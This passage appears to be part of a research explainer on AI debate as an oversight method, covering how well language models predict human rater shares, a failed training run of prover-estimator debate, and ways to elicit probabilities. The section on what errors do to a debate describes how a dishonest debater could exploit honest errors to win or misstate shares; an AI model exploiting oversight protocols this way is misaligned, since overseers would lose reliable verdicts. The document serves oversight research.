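In both the random-answer protocol and prover-estimator debate, people answer only a few questions and language models answer the rest. A debater in the random-answer protocol has to predict what share of raters would say yes at each step. The estimator in prover-estimator debate has to give probabilities whose errors the prover can't find and exploit.

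A model can be good at estimating the correct answer and bad at predicting human answers, or the reverse. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item on which 60% of raters choose one label. If the majority label counts as correct, a model that chooses it with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but 100% is 40 percentage points too high as a prediction of the share of raters who chose that label.

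### Predicting the results of a survey

Surveys are a convenient test of the first job, because researchers can compare a model's prediction with the real shares. A common measure of error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the predicted shares p and the real shares q:

½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …).

If people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, and a model predicts 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the distance is 10 percentage points. For a yes-or-no question, the distance is the gap between the predicted and actual share of yes answers.

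*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 questions about economic issues from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans. Models predicted the answers of the whole sample and of six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants, both by stating the distribution directly and by answering many times in the role of a respondent. The study compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with post-trained versions of the same models, which developers have trained further to act as assistants.

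| Model | Error of stated distribution, in points | Error of sampled answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.2 | not tested |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 18.5 | 42.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 23.6 | 26.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 27.8 | 24.8 |
| Equal shares for all options | 27.1 | – |

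Claude Opus 4.6 has an average error of 14.2 points, about half that of a guess that gives every option the same share, but still far more than the theorem allows. With K = 1, an honest debater has to be within about 0.08 points of the true share, and 14.2 points is 170 times that. It is also 11 times the limit in the looser version of the protocol, which uses 10 in place of 150. No value of K would allow an error of 14.2 points, because the honest debater's margin is 1/(8d) and d is a whole number, so the margin can't exceed 12.5 points. The theorem also requires this accuracy on nearly every question, not just on average.

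Some of the error may come from the age of the survey. Pew collected the answers in 2019, and the models learned from text written up to 2024 or 2025. A debater would have the same problem if raters' opinions changed after its training.

If a company recruits new raters, its debaters would also need to predict how the new group differs from the old one. When the post-trained models played respondents from different groups, they exaggerated the differences to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70%.

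### Where the predictions are worst

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 collections of human answers, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and judgments about sentences. Their score is

100 × (1 − model's error / error of equal shares),

so a perfect prediction scores 100 and equal shares score 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. By the same formula, Claude Opus 4.6 would score about 48 on the Pew questions, while a debater accurate enough for K = 1 would need about 99.7.

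Larger models did better, and scores correlated strongly with performance on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94), so the newest models are probably better than the ones tested. Giving a model more time to reason did not help.

Post-training improved predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them on questions that divide people. Models were also particularly poor at predicting the answers of religious and ideological groups. The weakness on divisive questions is a problem for the random-answer protocol, which is meant to handle them.

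Ni and colleagues studied yes-or-no labels, which are closer to the answers raters give in the protocol. The labels recorded whether a post was hate speech, whether it expressed a certain emotion, and which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. They asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters what share of raters would say yes. The error, averaged over model sizes, ranged from 16 to 31 percentage points, depending on the labels and the prompt.

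These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because each item had only a handful of raters. If 60% of a large population would say yes and five people answer, the share of the five who say yes will differ from 60% by about 17 points on average, so even a model that correctly predicted 60% would appear to be off by that much.

The researchers also selected items on which between a third and half of the raters disagreed with the majority. Answering 50% for every one of these items would give an error of at most 17 points. The models' average errors were between 19 and 29 points, and even the best model in each setting rarely got below 17. The comparison favours the constant 50%, since the researchers chose the items for their even splits, but it shows that the models often failed to predict that raters would be divided.

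On the divided items, models trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did worst, beating ordinary post-trained models in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the models' reasoning and found that the reasoning models usually treated raters as if they would all apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary models wrote more about how people's backgrounds differ.

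Another weakness is that models tend to give a few standard figures. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) reports that models asked what share of raters gave each answer often reply with 90% and 10%, or 80% and 20%. For the repainting clause, where 62% of raters say yes, an estimate of 80% would be 18 points too high.

### People as predictors of other people

Randomness in human answers may explain only part of why they are hard to predict. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compares two halves of a human sample using Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along a scale to turn one distribution into the other. On two questionnaires, the halves were 0.05 and 0.03 apart, while simulated answers were on average 0.19 and 0.07 away from the human ones.

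For the first questionnaire, the distance varied widely around the average, from 0.04 to 0.36, depending on the model, the prompt and other settings. With some settings, the models' answers therefore matched people's about as well as another group of people's would, but researchers need human answers to find out which settings those are.

Debaters would benefit from knowing when to distrust their own predictions. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tried to forecast a model's error on US opinion polls from the wording of the question and the group of people answering. The forecasts explained 18% to 38% of the variation in error on new questions with one way of querying the model, but did worse than using the average error with another.

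### What such errors would do to a debate

Suppose an honest A is typically 14 points off. With K = 1, a dishonest B who objects at the first question that divides people will almost certainly win, whether or not A's overall claim is true.

An honest B that shares the error won't object, and the error then affects the outcome directly. With K = 1, if the plan for a true claim ends in yes in two thirds of runs, that share could drop to about 52%. For the lease, where K is about 3.5, errors of 14 points at every step could shift the result by up to 50 points.

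A wider margin would not fix this, because in the proof a dishonest A can get away with an error up to six times the largest error an honest A may make. A protocol that tolerated honest errors of 14 points would let a dishonest A misstate a share by up to 84 points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect debaters to learn more about human judgment as they train. Training language models on raters' answers does improve their predictions. Ni and colleagues trained two small language models on thousands of labelled examples to predict the share of yes answers. These models beat the much larger prompted ones on most of the collections, but their errors were still between 9 and 27 points. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for matching the full distribution of raters' answers instead of the majority label.

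The protocol would itself produce some training data of this kind, because each dispute measures one share very precisely. But if the debaters needed a thousand such examples, the printed protocol would use 20 billion human answers to supply them, even with K = 1. The version with 10 in place of 150 would use about 88 million. Ordinary surveys with many questions and a few hundred people each could teach a model the rough shares with far fewer human answers. They couldn't teach it to predict shares to within a fraction of a point, because their sampling error is larger than that.

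### Training a prover and an estimator

The estimator's task is easier in one way, because its probabilities can be far from the truth as long as the prover can't tell whether they are too high or too low. But the proof doesn't show whether training will find such an estimator.

Guan and Hou tried to train one. They used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct, then followed the protocol's rounds of splitting and estimating.

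Both players started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and were then trained separately. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human oracle, using a majority vote over several checks.

Training ran for up to 100 rounds:

1. The players held three debates on each claim in a batch.
2. The estimator trained on the oracle's verdicts, with the Brier score as its loss. This is ordinary supervised learning, so only the prover learned by reinforcement learning.
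3. Every fifth round, the prover trained on its rewards from the debates. It earned more for finding subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for arguments that led to the correct answer. A penalty kept it from moving too far from the original model.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from that of the original model. Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The estimator's scores were just as unstable, and the prover's reward stayed around zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

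A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model shows how the debates went wrong. The first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next was barely related to the first. The estimator gave every claim a probability near 50%, although its input included the passage.

A prover should easily beat an estimator that always outputs 50%. Under the protocol's scoring, a prover that could predict the answer to the last question would gain half a point each time in the final round. The prover didn't make this gain, which suggests that it couldn't predict the answers either, or that training gave it too little information to learn how to use its predictions.

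According to Guan and Hou, badly chosen subclaims make the oracle's verdicts noisy, which makes it hard for the estimator to learn, and a poor estimator gives the prover no clear reward to follow. They call this a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn.

### Whether the failure contradicts the theorem

It doesn't, and Guan and Hou say their results are not a refutation. They used the 2025 version of the protocol, which was corrected in July 2026, but neither version guarantees that training will succeed. The guarantee for trained players applies only near an equilibrium, and a prover that has barely changed from its starting point is no evidence that the players reached one.

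The experiment also violated several of the theorem's assumptions. Stability requires a fixed rule connecting subclaims to the claim they support, but the subclaims in the transcript had no such rule. The oracle was unreliable. The estimator could give separate probabilities for the subclaims, whereas the corrected protocol requires a joint distribution.

Guan and Hou's estimator learned from the oracle's verdicts on subclaims, including intermediate ones, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. In a debate about questions that people can't answer directly, nobody could supply those verdicts, and the estimator would have to learn from the game's rewards alone.

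Guan and Hou argue that the failures are structural and not a result of small models. Their experiment can't settle this, because the debates were short and even the largest model was small, a limitation they list first. Kenton and colleagues got useful results by training a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against a critic, but in a much simpler kind of debate that didn't split claims into subclaims. Guan and Hou also never tested an obfuscated argument, which is the problem the protocol was designed to solve. They don't report how often the debates ended in the right answer compared with the two simpler methods they describe as baselines.

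Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can check whether training worked by looking at the prover's average payoff. A payoff well below what an honest prover with stable arguments is guaranteed is a sign that training failed. In this experiment the payoff was around zero, so developers would have had reason not to trust the prover's answers.

For a second attempt, Guan and Hou suggest fixing the parts one at a time. Developers would first make sure the oracle gives consistent verdicts, then collect subclaims that really support their main claims, and train the estimator on those until it is calibrated. The two players would train against each other only after that, with many estimator updates for each prover update, and tests with hidden flaws would come last.

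### Three ways to get a probability from a model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways for an estimator to produce its numbers:

- **Token probabilities.** Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If the question is whether a clause binds the tenant, the probability of "yes" can serve as the estimate. This takes a single run, but the order and labels of the answer options can affect the result.
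- **Repeated sampling.** The model answers the same question many times, and the share of yeses is the estimate. Ten runs can only give multiples of ten points, with a standard error of up to 16 points.

Guan and Hou used a third method, in which the model writes down a probability. Small models sometimes fail to do this. Some debates in their untrained baseline appeared to have a perfect Brier score of zero because the estimator had not given a valid probability.

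Having a post-trained model state a number works best for predicting how people will answer. Hu and colleagues found this clearly better than using token probabilities. Ni and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling in 120 settings. The stated share was closer to the raters' share in 92.5% of them, or 98.3% on items where raters were divided, though sampling was better at picking the majority label.

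The comparison by Ni and colleagues put sampling at a disadvantage because their prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that predicts 62% of raters will say yes should then answer yes every time, so sampling it gives an estimate of 100%. Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models to answer as individual respondents, but post-trained models still did far worse when sampled. The post-trained models' answers varied much less than those of base models, even at a setting that makes the output more random.

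These results concern what other people would say. They don't show which method gives the best probability that a claim is true, which is what an estimator needs. Training on checkable problems may improve those probabilities while making models worse at predicting people's answers. Ni and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yoon and colleagues that this kind of reasoning makes models better calibrated about their own answers, although it made them worse at predicting disagreement.

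Stated numbers are also unreliable for the joint distribution, because ten subclaims have 1,024 possible patterns of yes and no, too many for a model to list reliably. With sampling, the model can answer all ten subclaims together, so each run gives one complete pattern. In the RSA-2048 debate, each run would place the factor in one range, so no sample would imply that there is no factor. Token probabilities can also give the joint distribution if the model answers the subclaims in order, each in light of its earlier answers.

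### Models in place of the judge

Guan and Hou's oracle was a language model, and developers may also want to replace human raters with a model to save money. In the random-answer protocol, the debaters would then be predicting the model's answers instead of people's. If 62% of people say yes to the repainting clause but a model says yes in 98 of 100 runs, the debater that predicts 98% wins. The theorem would still hold, but with the model's answers as the definition of truth.

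A model can also be poor at stating probabilities. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. After each round, the judge gave the probability that each debater's answer was correct. These probabilities stayed near 50% for four rounds, and the judge nearly always requested more debate. They moved apart only in the fifth round, when the prompt included a reminder that the judge had to decide.

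That experiment tested whether noise could make debate easier to learn. In a repeated game, regret is how much more a player could have scored by making the single best move every time. If a player can only look up the exact best reply to past play, no efficient method can in general avoid regret that grows with √N, where N is the number of possible moves. Adding random noise before choosing the reply reduces this to about √(T ln N) over T rounds. The difference is enormous when the moves are sentences. If N is 2^1000, for example, √N is about 10^150 and ln N is about 693.

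To imitate this in a debate, Chen and colleagues showed each debater the judge's probabilities with different random noise added (standard deviation 20 points). In a second condition, they made the debaters' choice of words more random, and in a third they did both. The judge picked the correct answer more often in all three conditions than without noise, and most often in the third (p = 0.045).

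This is weak evidence, since a result of that size could easily occur by chance in one of three comparisons. The models also did not learn in the usual sense, because the noisy figures appeared only in their prompts and were not used to train them.
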